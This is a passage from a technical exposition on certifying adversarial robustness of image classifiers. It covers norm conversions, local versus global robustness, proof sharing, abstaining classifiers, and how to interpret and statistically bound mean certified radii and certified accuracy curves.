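For ordinary perturbation balls, a certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but often a much weaker one. A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so a certified ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or 0.031, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.031. Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius requires dividing it by the square root of the number of input values, which for CIFAR-10 is √3,072, or about 55. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, a little over 2/255.

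The radius also depends on the units. If pixel values range from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same ℓ∞ perturbation has size 8 instead of 0.031. Many systems rescale images before the network sees them, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a certified radius of 0.1 after rescaling corresponds to 0.025 on the original scale. When red, green and blue have different standard deviations, an ℓ∞ ball in the rescaled values allows a different amount of change in each color of the original image.

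Under some norms, the size of a perturbation depends on the image's resolution. Replacing each pixel of an image and its perturbation with a block of four identical pixels leaves the perturbation looking the same and its ℓ∞ size unchanged, but doubles its ℓ2 size and quadruples its ℓ1 size. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore allows a much fainter overall change on a large photograph than on a thumbnail.

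Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so any two different images are at least 1/255 apart in all three norms. A ball with a smaller radius around an image contains infinitely many points, but the image itself is the only one that such a file can store.

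## Why the radius is computed separately for each input

A certificate for one input establishes local robustness, meaning that the prediction is the same throughout one perturbation ball. Global robustness would be a single guarantee for the whole network. Its simplest definition requires any two inputs within distance r of each other to receive the same prediction, which no useful classifier satisfies for any positive r. Even when many inputs are equally robust, a proof for one usually relies on facts about the neurons that may be false for another.

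### No positive radius holds everywhere

In the running example, every input (a, 0) with a above 0.25 has a true radius of a − 0.25. No single positive radius r holds for the whole network, because the input (0.25 + r/2, 0) has a true radius of only r/2. For r = 0.1, this input is (0.3, 0) and its true radius is 0.05.

The same problem affects every classifier that predicts more than one class. Take two inputs with different predictions and draw a straight line between them. The midpoint's prediction must differ from the prediction at one of the ends, so keep the half between the midpoint and that end, and repeat. After 20 halvings, the two ends are about a million times closer together, but their predictions still differ. Enough halvings bring them closer than any positive r.

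This argument requires only that the input space is connected, meaning one can move continuously from any input to any other, and that the classifier gives a prediction at every point on the way. Better training can therefore move the decision boundary but can't remove it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, likewise note that only a degenerate model can be locally robust at every point.

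A similar limit applies to ordinary image files, even though they store pixel values in steps of 1/255 and the halving must eventually stop. Any stored image can be turned into any other by changing one pixel value by one step at a time. If the two images have different predictions, the prediction must change at one of these steps. The images before and after that step differ by only 1/255 in one value, so no radius above 1/255 holds for all stored images. A ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no stored image except the one at its center.

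A more serious objection is that the images near a boundary may be meaningless blends that no camera would produce. If real data lie far from every boundary, the same positive radius can hold for all of them. Suppose that in practice the running example only receives inputs with x₁ ≥ 1. The margin is never below 2x₁ − 0.5, and this single bound proves that all of these infinitely many inputs have an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.75.

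The proof works because "x₁ is at least 1" describes the data exactly. Nobody has such a description of all photographs of cats, so a verifier can't check them all at once. Real test images are also often close to a boundary, as Salman and colleagues' results for a small MNIST network showed.

### Why a proof for one image fails for another

A verifier's proof relies on the neurons' ranges, which ReLUs are active, and the slopes of the relaxation, all of which can change when the ball is centered on a different input.

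The network in the running example predicts the second class at (−1, 0). In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around this input, both ReLUs receive values between −1.8 and −0.2 and output zero. The margin is therefore 0.5 throughout the ball, which proves that the prediction doesn't change there. The network also predicts the second class at (0, 0), with the same margin of 0.5. But a verifier that reused this proof at (0, 0) would falsely certify a radius of 0.4, because the true radius there is only 0.25.

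A global Lipschitz constant holds for every input, so it can be computed in advance, whereas a local one has to be recomputed for each new point, as Leino and colleagues point out. The certified radius still differs between inputs because it also depends on the margin. In the running example, the product of norms certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.375 at (1, 0) but only 0.125 at (0.5, 0), where the margin is smaller.

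### Sharing parts of a proof

A whole proof for one input rarely works for another, but its later steps can sometimes be reused. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that stores templates, which are sets of hidden-layer values already proved to lead to one class. For a new image, the verifier computes the possible values up to that layer. If they all lie within a template, it can skip the remaining layers.

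In the running example, a template could contain all cases in which both ReLUs output at least 0.3, since the margin is then at least 0.1. Both ReLUs output at least 0.4 throughout the ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3 around (1, 0) and (2, 1). The template therefore certifies both balls, but the verifier must first compute the ReLUs' ranges for each ball.

Fischer and colleagues built templates from MNIST training images and tried them on the test images, using a network with five layers of 100 neurons. With up to 25 box-shaped templates per digit at the fourth layer, 57.6% of the ℓ∞ balls around test images matched a template at radius 0.05, and 45.8% did at 0.1. More elaborate templates at two layers raised these shares to 65.2% and 54.5%.

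The time savings were much smaller. At radius 0.05, the best configuration reduced the time for the whole test set by 17%, from 292 to 241 seconds. Every new image still had to pass through the first three or four layers, and checking for a match also took time. This network had also undergone certified training, and similar digits may share proofs more easily than photographs do.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied an easier case, in which all the proofs concern the same image. Their verifier checked many sets of pixels that an attacker could change arbitrarily. They ran 750,000 checks per network, on ten images. An earlier method with templates at fixed layers made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by 1% to 14% on others. It found no matches on CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training.

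Das and colleagues attribute this variation to unstable neurons, which are those whose sign is uncertain. A template that covers many checks must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If different checks make different neurons unstable, the template needs so many approximations that the verifier can no longer prove it safe. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample checks per image and uses templates only where they are likely to save time. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method. Das and colleagues leave sharing templates between images to future work.

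### Letting the classifier abstain

The boundary argument assumes that the classifier always outputs a class. Leino and colleagues instead let it abstain. They call a classifier globally robust at ε if it never assigns different classes to two inputs within distance ε of each other, where abstaining does not count as a class. The classifier can then separate its classes with a strip in which it abstains.

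Their networks, called GloRo Nets, add one output for abstaining. Suppose the highest score is y_j, and K_i limits how fast each score y_i can change. Within distance ε, a rival can gain at most (K_i + K_j)ε on the leader. The score for abstaining is the largest value of

y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε

over all rivals i. If this exceeds y_j, the network abstains. Otherwise no rival can overtake the leader within distance ε, so every input that receives an answer has a certified radius of ε.

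This local test also gives a global guarantee. If two inputs both receive answers and are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both balls. The original network gives the midpoint only one prediction, so the two answers must agree.

The running example has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 2, so for ε = 0.1 the network abstains when the margin is between −0.2 and 0.2. For inputs of the form (x₁, 0), this happens when x₁ is between 0.15 and 0.35, an interval of width 2ε.

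A network that always abstains would also satisfy the definition, so accuracy matters too. Leino and colleagues trained their networks to answer correctly without abstaining, which also kept the Lipschitz constants small. The table gives their results for ℓ2 perturbations.

| Dataset | ε | Correct without abstaining | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
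| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network therefore abstains on about 24% of the images that it would otherwise classify correctly. In return, certification is much faster. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds with an eight-layer network, compared with about 42 minutes for an earlier method based on convex relaxation.

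The guarantee covers all inputs, including untested ones, but only if the Lipschitz constants are valid upper bounds. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that attackers could exploit unsound implementations of such certifiers in certain circumstances.

### Requiring robustness only above a confidence threshold

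*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) excludes uncertain predictions instead. Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class, which the network computes by exponentiating every class's score and dividing the predicted class's exponential by the sum of them all. If an input's confidence is above a threshold, the paper's definition requires every input within the permitted distance to receive the same class. At a boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so neither can have a probability above 0.5.

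With two classes and a margin m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the running example, a confidence above 0.75 requires a margin above ln 3, or about 1.10. Because the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 2, every input with confidence above 0.75 has an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.54.

For other networks, Athavale and colleagues connect two copies, one for each input of a pair, and give the combined network to the verifier Marabou. They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data, such as credit records. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. They proved the other three networks robust above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The method only works for a few classes because the error bound of its softmax approximation grows from about 0.01 for two classes to about 0.5 for ten, which is too large for any useful threshold.

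Athavale, Teuber and colleagues found this definition too strict for some networks that seem secure (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). Suppose the threshold is 80% and a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence. If a small change to the image makes it predict "cat" with 60% confidence, the network violates the 2024 definition. Their symmetric definition forbids a change of class only when both predictions exceed the threshold. This is equivalent to Leino and colleagues' definition for a classifier that abstains at or below the threshold, and it suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person.

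Their tool, TwoSafe, also bounds the difference between the two copies directly. On a network with the same weights as the running example, separate bounds allow two copies with identical inputs to differ by up to 1, while the direct bound correctly gives 0. TwoSafe handled networks up to 500 ReLUs wide or up to six layers deep with 50 ReLUs per layer. These networks took up to 561 input values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Local verifiers already handle networks with thousands of neurons.

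### Limiting the share of exceptions

A weaker kind of global guarantee allows exceptions but limits how common they are. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a random sample of inputs, check the local robustness of each and infer a probabilistic guarantee for the rest. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input values or classes, so the method can cover networks too large for formal verification.

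*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a certificate that needs many runs of the network with a faster test, and uses a sample of inputs to set how strict the test should be. For a large ImageNet classifier, the test needed one run per image instead of 1,950. The expected error rate was limited to 5%, where an error means approving an input whose prediction an attacker has changed. The test approved 56% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for the full certificate. The 5% limit is an average over future inputs and does not apply to any particular image or class.

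### A new image needs its own certificate

Suppose a verifier has certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 for each of 10,000 test images. If a new image is at a distance d of less than 0.02 from one of them, its radius is at least 0.02 − d. But a new photograph will almost never be that close to a test image, since even shifting an image by one pixel can change some values by nearly 1. The certificates alone don't establish a radius for an image farther away, even if it looks similar to a test image, so the verifier has to run again for that image.

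Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure for a system in use, which is to certify each input as it arrives, use the prediction if certification succeeds, and abstain otherwise. The input may already contain an attacker's perturbation, and the original is usually unavailable, but the certificate is still useful. If the attacker moved the original by at most r, the original lies in the ball of radius r around the received input, so a certificate for that ball proves that the network would have given the original the same prediction.

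## What the mean of certified radii states

A certificate covers one input, but most of the certified radii quoted so far are averages over 10 or 100 images. The mean certified radius of a sample is the sum of its certified radii divided by the number of images. For n images with certified radii r₁, …, rₙ, it is

r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n.

Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the true radii of the same images, with mean R̄. If the verifier is sound, rᵢ ≤ Rᵢ for every image i. Averaging these inequalities gives r̄ ≤ R̄, so the mean certified radius is a proved lower bound on the mean true radius of these images.

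The mean of certified radii is not a lower bound for any particular image. The table shows interval arithmetic applied to three inputs from the running example, using the ℓ∞ norm.

| Input | True radius | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (0.26, 0) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.337 | 0.168 |

Each certified radius is below the true radius for the same input, so the mean certified radius, 0.168, is below the mean true radius, 0.337. But the mean true radius exceeds two of the three true radii, and the mean certified radius is nearly 17 times the true radius of the third input, (0.26, 0). The mean certified radius is therefore not a safe perturbation size for all three inputs, because lowering x₁ by 0.01 at (0.26, 0) already changes the prediction.

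The mean implies that at least one image has a true radius of r̄ or more, because the numbers in a list can't all be below their average. If the largest possible certified radius is known, the mean also gives a lower bound on the share of images whose certified radius reaches a given value. Suppose the mean is 0.1, no certified radius exceeds 0.4, and a share p of the images has a certified radius of at least 0.05. The mean is then at most 0.4p + 0.05(1 − p), so p is at least 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. The mean isn't enough to identify which images these are.

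Changing the predictions for all n images requires perturbations whose sizes add up to at least n·r̄, the mean certified radius multiplied by the number of images. In the example, this bound is 0.505. It is rarely of practical interest, because most definitions of an attack limit the perturbation of each image separately.

### From the sample to other images

The inequality r̄ ≤ R̄ applies only to the images in the sample. A statement about a larger population, such as all images from the same source, requires a random sample and holds at some confidence level rather than with certainty.

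Hoeffding's inequality gives such a statement under weak assumptions. Suppose someone draws n images independently and at random, and every certified radius lies between 0 and M. The probability that the sample mean differs from the population mean by t or more is then at most 2e^(−2nt²/M²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

t = M·√(ln 40 / (2n)).

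A researcher can ensure that no recorded radius exceeds M by never testing a ball with a radius larger than M. An image that is robust beyond M is then recorded as M. For M = 0.4, the half-widths are as follows.

| Images | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0054 |

The lower end of the interval is a lower bound on the population's mean certified radius, and therefore also on its mean true radius. For the radii in the 2018 papers, these intervals are too wide to be useful. Fast-Lin's mean certified ℓ∞ radius over 100 images was 0.022 for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Subtracting the half-width of 0.054 gives −0.032, which is weaker than the trivial bound of 0. Reducing the half-width to 0.001 would require about 295,000 images.

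If a researcher certifies all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, the mean certified radius has no sampling error for that set, but the mean for future images remains uncertain.

### When a narrower interval is justified

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread, in which half of the radii are 0 and half are M. Actual radii usually vary much less. The common alternative uses the sample standard deviation s. For 100 images, the half-width is about 0.2s, which is 0.001 when s is 0.005.

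This interval assumes that sample means are approximately normally distributed. With 100 images, that is reasonable unless a few extreme radii dominate the mean. With 10 images, it is much riskier. Suppose 99% of all images have a radius of 0.01 and the other 1% have a radius of 0.4, so the population mean is 0.0139. A random sample of 10 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the rare images. All ten radii are then 0.01, the standard deviation is zero, and the interval is the single value 0.01, which misses the population mean. This estimate is too low, which is the safe direction. If the rare images had radii near zero instead, a sample that missed them would give an estimate that is too high.

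The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the measured spread without assuming a normal distribution. Its half-width includes a term proportional to M/n, so it helps only with large samples. For s = 0.005 and M = 0.4, the half-width is about 0.043 with 100 images, which is hardly better than Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 images it is about 0.0006, roughly a tenth of Hoeffding's half-width.

Another option is to choose a smaller M. If the search never tests a ball larger than 0.05, Hoeffding's half-width for 100 images falls from 0.054 to 0.007. The mean of these capped radii is still a lower bound on the mean true radius. But the researcher has to choose the cap in advance. Setting M to the largest radius in the sample is not valid, because other images may have larger ones.

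With very few images, the median is easier to work with than the mean, because one extreme image can't move it far and a confidence interval for it requires neither a maximum nor a normal distribution. Salman and colleagues measured radii on only ten images per dataset and reported 95% confidence intervals for their median gaps. A randomly drawn value is equally likely to fall above or below the population median. The chance that at most one of ten values falls on a given side is 11/1,024, so the range from the second-smallest to the second-largest value contains the population median with a probability of about 98%. An interval for the median does not apply to the mean, which can be far from the median.

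### How researchers choose images and targets

None of these intervals accounts for systematic choices about which cases to include. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, by Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), is useful here because it reports its averages in more than one way. Carlini and colleagues used the complete verifier Reluplex to find true radii for two small MNIST networks, one of them adversarially trained. The table compares their design with three others.

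| Study | Images | Target classes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 100 random test images | mostly one random class per image | mean radius, skipping misclassified images |
| Boopathy and colleagues | 10 random test images, 100 for two networks | one random class per image | mean radius |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10 arbitrarily selected test images | all nine other classes | mean radius for finished runs and for all runs |
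| Salman and colleagues | 10 test images per dataset | any other class | median gap to the attack bound |

The 90 image-target pairs of Carlini and colleagues are not 90 independent observations, because each image contributes nine of them. They noticed that when the attack they tested missed the smallest perturbation by a wide margin for one target, it often did so for the same image's other targets. On the adversarially trained network, the smallest perturbations for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% better than the attack's. A confidence interval should therefore treat the data as ten averages, one per image. With M = 0.4, treating them as 90 independent values would shrink Hoeffding's half-width from 0.17 to 0.057 without justification. Strictly speaking, neither interval applies, because "arbitrarily selected" images are not a random sample.

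Other researchers take the first images of a test set. This makes the result easy to reproduce, but can bias it if the order of the images is related to their difficulty. MNIST's creators describe its first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. The mean over the first 100 may therefore be higher than the mean over the whole test set, and a confidence interval would not reveal this bias.

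### Random targets and the nearest class

An image's untargeted radius is the smallest of its targeted radii, so for the same images, the mean radius for random targets is at least as high as the untargeted mean. Weng and colleagues measured the difference with Fast-Lin. The table shows their mean ℓ∞ radii for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048.

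| Target class | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other class (untargeted) | 0.01808 | 0.00136 | 0.00950 |
| Class with the second-highest score | 0.01830 | 0.00137 | 0.00950 |
| Random class | 0.02216 | 0.00170 | 0.02351 |
| Class with the lowest score | 0.02432 | 0.00188 | 0.03416 |

Choosing target classes at random raised the certified mean by 23% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. Targeting the class with the second-highest score gave almost the same mean as the untargeted minimum, so on these networks that class usually had the smallest certified radius, or close to it.

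The choice of target affected the attack bounds much more than the certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the attack bounds were about 2.5 times as high for random targets as for untargeted attacks. A verifier therefore appears looser when targets are random. The mean attack bound was 14 times the mean certified radius for random targets, compared with 7 times for untargeted attacks.

The mean certified radius for distant targets can exceed the mean true radius against untargeted attacks. On the smallest MNIST network, with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified a mean radius of 0.0448 against the class with the lowest score. Reluplex found a mean true radius of 0.0415 against the class with the second-highest score, and the mean untargeted radius can't be larger than that if the averages cover the same images. So 0.0448 is a correct lower bound for the targets it covers, but not for attacks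 that may aim for any class.

The choice of target class matters less when a comparison uses the same kind of target throughout. Adversarial training multiplied Fast-Lin's mean certified radius on the three-layer MNIST network by 8.1 for the second-highest-scoring class, 7.8 for random classes and 8.3 for the lowest-scoring class.

When targets are chosen at random, drawing new ones for the same images would also change the mean. Averaging over all nine targets, as Carlini and colleagues did, removes this variation, but the result is still not an untargeted mean.

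### Misclassified images

A misclassified image also has a positive true radius. A researcher can include its certified radius in the mean, leave the image out, or count its radius as zero. Weng and colleagues left misclassified images out.

If a network classifies a share a of the images correctly and those images have a mean certified radius of c, counting the misclassified images as zero gives an overall mean of a·c. This made little difference for Weng and colleagues' three-layer MNIST network, which classified 98.5% of the test images correctly. For less accurate networks, it can change which network has the higher mean. Suppose network A classifies 95% of the images correctly with a mean radius of 0.020, and network B classifies 60% correctly with a mean of 0.030. B has the higher mean if the misclassified images are excluded, but if they count as zero, A has a mean of 0.019 and B has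 0.018.

Leaving out misclassified images means that two networks may be judged on different images. If one network misclassifies most of the difficult images, its mean covers mainly the easy ones, which probably have larger radii. The average certified radius used in randomized smoothing avoids this by counting each misclassified image as having a radius of zero.

### Verifiers that run out of time

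Carlini and colleagues ran a bisection for each image-target pair, using an attack bound as the initial upper value. The search stopped when the upper and lower values were less than 0.001 apart. If Reluplex ran out of time first, they recorded the last upper value.

For ℓ∞ perturbations of the network with ordinary training, only 38 of the 90 searches finished. The mean radius was 0.038 for these 38 pairs and 0.061 for all 90. From these two numbers one can calculate the mean recorded value for the 52 unfinished pairs:

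(90 × 0.061 − 38 × 0.038)/52 ≈ 0.078.

The same calculation for the attack's original perturbations also gives about 0.078, so Reluplex had hardly improved on the attack for the unfinished pairs. Nobody knows how much smaller the true radii of those pairs are.

The mean true radius over all 90 pairs lies between about 0.016 and 0.061. The upper end is a published mean that uses upper bounds for the unfinished pairs. The other published mean, 0.038, covers only the 38 finished pairs, so it is not a lower bound for all 90. A lower bound requires a radius that Reluplex proved for each unfinished pair. Without those values, the only safe choice is 0, which gives 38 × 0.038/90, or about 0.016. The last lower values from the searches would have narrowed this range.

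For ℓ1 perturbations, only 6 of the 90 searches finished. Their mean radius was 1.731, compared with 7.492 for all pairs, so the finished cases were clearly not typical. Carlini and colleagues note that searches took longer when the initial distance was larger, which suggests that excluding the timeouts mostly removes pairs with large attack bounds.

The treatment of timeouts also affects how much adversarial training appears to help. The table compares the mean ℓ∞ radii of the two networks.

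| Pairs included | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished searches for each network (38 and 81) | 0.038 | 0.193 | 5.1 |
| Pairs that finished on both networks (35) | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| All 90 pairs, with upper values for timeouts | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |

Carlini and colleagues based their conclusion on the 35 shared pairs. This is the fairest of the three comparisons because it uses the same pairs for both networks and the radii are nearly exact. It proves that adversarial training increased the mean radius on these pairs by a factor of about 4.2. The increase might differ for the other 55 pairs.

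The mean over the 35 pairs does not show that adversarial training reduced the true radius on 7 of them, by an average of 12.8%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that one should test a defense on many images, but left open how to choose a representative set.

An incomplete verifier such as CROWN makes timeouts easier to handle, because bisection can return the largest radius certified so far, or 0 if there is none. Every image can then stay in the sample, and the mean remains a lower bound.

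### Ten images and a hundred

The tables in CNN-Cert show how reliable such small samples are. Boopathy and colleagues used 10 random images and targets for most networks, so that slow verifiers could finish, and repeated the measurements with 100 images for two MNIST networks. They tested two versions of their method, one that uses Fast-Lin's parallel lines around each ReLU and an adaptive one that chooses the lower slope separately, as CROWN does. They compared both with a bound based on the product of the layers' norms.

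| Network and norm | Method | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, ℓ∞ | adaptive | 0.0120 | 0.0124 |
| LeNet, ℓ2 | adaptive | 0.0654 | 0.0678 |
| LeNet, ℓ2 | parallel lines | 0.0617 | 0.0638 |
| LeNet, ℓ2 | product of norms | 0.0600 | 0.0672 |
| 4-layer network, ℓ∞ | adaptive | 0.0492 | 0.0500 |

Boopathy and colleagues concluded that averages over 10 and 100 images are similar. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the adaptive method's mean ℓ∞ radius increased by 3%, from 0.0120 to 0.0124. For the four-layer network, it increased by less than 2%.

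This agreement suggests that certified radii don't vary enormously between images on these two networks, and that the first ten images were roughly representative. But the close match could be partly luck. If the standard deviation of LeNet's radii were 0.004, a third of their mean, the means of two independent samples of 10 and 100 images would typically differ by about 0.0013, but they would still agree to within 0.0004 about a quarter of the time. The match also doesn't establish that ten images are enough for the CIFAR-10, residual and Tiny ImageNet networks, for which the paper gives no results on 100 images.

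Ten images were clearly too few to rank methods with similar means. On LeNet in ℓ2, the version with parallel lines had a higher mean than the product of norms on ten images (0.0617 vs. 0.0600) but a lower one on 100 (0.0638 vs. 0.0672). The adaptive version's lead over the product of norms shrank from 9% to 1%.

The mean radius from the product of norms probably changed more because each certified radius is the margin divided by a constant. If the constant is the same for every image, the mean radius rises in proportion to the sample's mean margin. The radii from the two linear methods also depend on which neurons are unstable around each image.

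### A simple bound with a larger mean

Boopathy and colleagues describe the product of norms as very loose and report that CNN-Cert certifies significantly larger radii. This is true of most rows in their tables, but not of a four-layer MNIST network with batch normalization, which rescales and shifts its inputs using averages stored during training. The table shows this network's mean radii.

| Norm | CNN-Cert, adaptive | Product of norms | Attack bound |
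|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0105 | 0.0011 | 0.0785 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0333 | 0.3023 | 0.8678 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0604 | 0.1053 | 6.1088 |

In ℓ2, the simpler method's mean is nine times as large. If its certificates are valid, they also improve the results in the other two norms. A perturbation's ℓ2 size never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so an ℓ2 radius is also a valid ℓ1 radius. That gives a mean ℓ1 radius of at least 0.3023, higher than either method's own ℓ1 result. For ℓ∞, dividing the ℓ2 mean by 28, the square root of the number of input values (784), gives 0.0108, slightly more than CNN-Cert's 0.0105. Both comparisons assume that the rows cover the same images and targets.

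The product of norms can certify a larger mean ℓ2 radius than a linear relaxation. No theorem guarantees that the relaxation does better in ℓ2, and in the running example the product of norms gives the exact ℓ2 radius at (1, 0). On Boopathy and colleagues' two-layer MNIST network, the mean ℓ2 radius was 0.2574 for the product of norms and 0.1572 for CNN-Cert. In one of Weng and colleagues' results, on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the mean ℓ2 radius against the class with the lowest score was 0.237 for the product of norms and 0.207 for Fast-Lin.

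Still, the batch-normalization result needs checking. Compared with a four-layer network of the same size without batch normalization in the same table, the batch-normalized network has a mean ℓ2 attack bound 3.6 times lower and a CNN-Cert mean 5.4 times lower, but a product-of-norms mean 6 times higher. This could be a real property of the trained weights, or the program could have left the rescaling in the batch-normalization layers out of the product. That omission would make the Lipschitz constant too small, and the certificates might be false. The mean attack bound of 0.8678 is above the product-of-norms mean of 0.3023, so comparing the means doesn't reveal an error. Comparing the two values image by image would be a stronger test, because a single certified radius above the attack bound for the same image and target would prove that the certificate is wrong.

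If two methods are sound, they can be combined by taking the larger certified radius for each image. That radius is also certified, and the mean of these radii is at least as high as either method's mean.

### Why a gain in the mean is not a typical gain

CNN-Cert's tables list percentage improvements, such as 21% for an increase in the mean from 0.0406 to 0.0491. This is the increase of the mean, not the average increase per image. If rᵢ is an image's old radius and gᵢ its relative gain, the gain in the mean is

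(r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ)/(r₁ + … + rₙ).

Images with large certified radii count more toward the percentage increase in the mean. Suppose an old verifier certifies a radius of 0.10 for one image and 0.01 for another. If a new verifier raises only the first radius, to 0.13, the mean increases by 27%, while the individual gains average 15% (30% and 0%). If it raises only the second, to 0.02, the mean increases by 9%, while the individual gains average 50% (0% and 100%).

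In the study by Carlini and colleagues, the mean perturbation size for the six ℓ1 searches that finished on the ordinary network fell from 1.94 for the attack to 1.731 for Reluplex. That is a decrease of 11%, but the individual improvements averaged 34.9%.

Percentages can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues say that adversarial training improved the mean radius by 423%, from 0.039 to 0.165. The new mean is 423% of the old one, so the increase is 323%. On Tiny ImageNet, CNN-Cert's table lists a 24% improvement for an increase from 0.0002 to 0.0003, although the printed radii give 50%. The 24% presumably comes from the unrounded radii, so the printed ones are too coarse to check it.

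### Comparing verifiers on the same images

The mean is most useful for comparing verifiers on the same network, images and targets, because the true radii are then the same for both. If the true radii have mean R̄ and verifiers A and B have mean certified radii r̄ and s̄, the average distances to the true radii are R̄ − r̄ and R̄ − s̄. These differ by s̄ − r̄, which doesn't depend on R̄. The sound verifier with the higher mean is therefore closer to the true radii on average, even when the true radii are unknown. In the running example, the mean for the three inputs is 0.337 with CROWN and 0.168 with interval arithmetic, so CROWN is closer by 0.168 on average.

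Using the same images can also reduce sampling error, because images with large radii under one verifier often have large radii under the other. The error then depends on the spread of the differences rather than the spread of the radii. Boopathy and colleagues' two samples fit this well. On LeNet, the adaptive version's ℓ∞ mean was 6% higher than the parallel-line version's with both 10 and 100 images. On the four-layer network, the gain was 21% with 10 images and 20% with 100. These two versions share most of their computation, so their radii rise and fall together, unlike those from the product of norms.

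The ranking applies only to the networks and norms tested. On Weng and colleagues' two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin had a higher ℓ∞ mean than Fast-Lip (0.031 against 0.025) but a lower ℓ1 mean (3.88 against 5.10). Boopathy and colleagues' adaptive version usually had a higher mean than the version with parallel lines, but its ℓ2 mean was 22% lower on a network with five residual blocks. The adaptive version chooses the slope that encloses each ReLU most tightly, which does not always give the tightest bound on the margin.

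The true radii no longer cancel when the certified means come from different networks. Boopathy and colleagues found that LeNet had much larger certified radii without its pooling layers and suggested that CNN-Cert could help in the search for more robust architectures. In ℓ∞, removing the pooling layers raised the certified mean from 0.0120 to 0.0273, but the mean attack bound fell from 0.1705 to 0.1240. The mean true radius is therefore between 0.0120 and 0.1705 with pooling and between 0.0273 and 0.1240 without it, so either network could be more robust on these images.

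## Certified accuracy, radius curves and distributions

A mean certified radius of 0.1 can come from images that all have a radius of 0.1, or from a few very robust images among many fragile ones. Certified accuracy separates these cases by counting images instead of averaging their radii. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves safe throughout the perturbation ball of a chosen radius ε. If 600 of 1,000 images meet both conditions at ε = 2/255, the certified accuracy is 60%.

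A proof for one ball also covers every smaller ball around the same image, so certified accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. The radius curve plots certified accuracy against ε. With n test images, the curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and drops by 1/n at the certified radius of each correctly classified image. It therefore shows the whole distribution of certified radii, but not which radius belongs to which image.

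### The mean as an area

Let rᵢ be the certified radius of image i, with a misclassified image counted as 0, and let C(ε) be the certified accuracy at ε. Image i adds 1/n to C(ε) for every ε from 0 up to rᵢ and nothing beyond. Under the curve, this is a strip of height 1/n and length rᵢ, so its area is rᵢ/n. Adding the strips of all the images gives

∫₀^∞ C(ε) dε = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

The mean certified radius is therefore the area under the radius curve. In the running example, interval arithmetic gave certified radii of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.005 for three inputs. The curve is at 100% up to a radius of 0.005, 67% up to 0.125 and 33% up to 0.375. Its area is 0.005 + 0.120 × 2/3 + 0.250 × 1/3, or 0.168, which is the mean from the previous section.

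Because the curve never rises, a single point on it gives a lower bound on the mean radius. A certified accuracy of 60% at 2/255 implies a mean of at least 0.6 × 2/255, or about 0.0047. A single point gives no upper bound unless the radii have a known maximum, since the curve could have a long tail.

### Two models with similar means

Suppose model A has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.02 on nine images and 0.82 on a tenth, while model B has a radius of 0.09 on all ten. A has the higher mean radius, 0.10 compared with 0.09. But at ε = 0.05, A's certified accuracy is 10% and B's is 100%. A's certified accuracy curve is above B's only between 0.09 and 0.82, where only A's tenth image is still certified.

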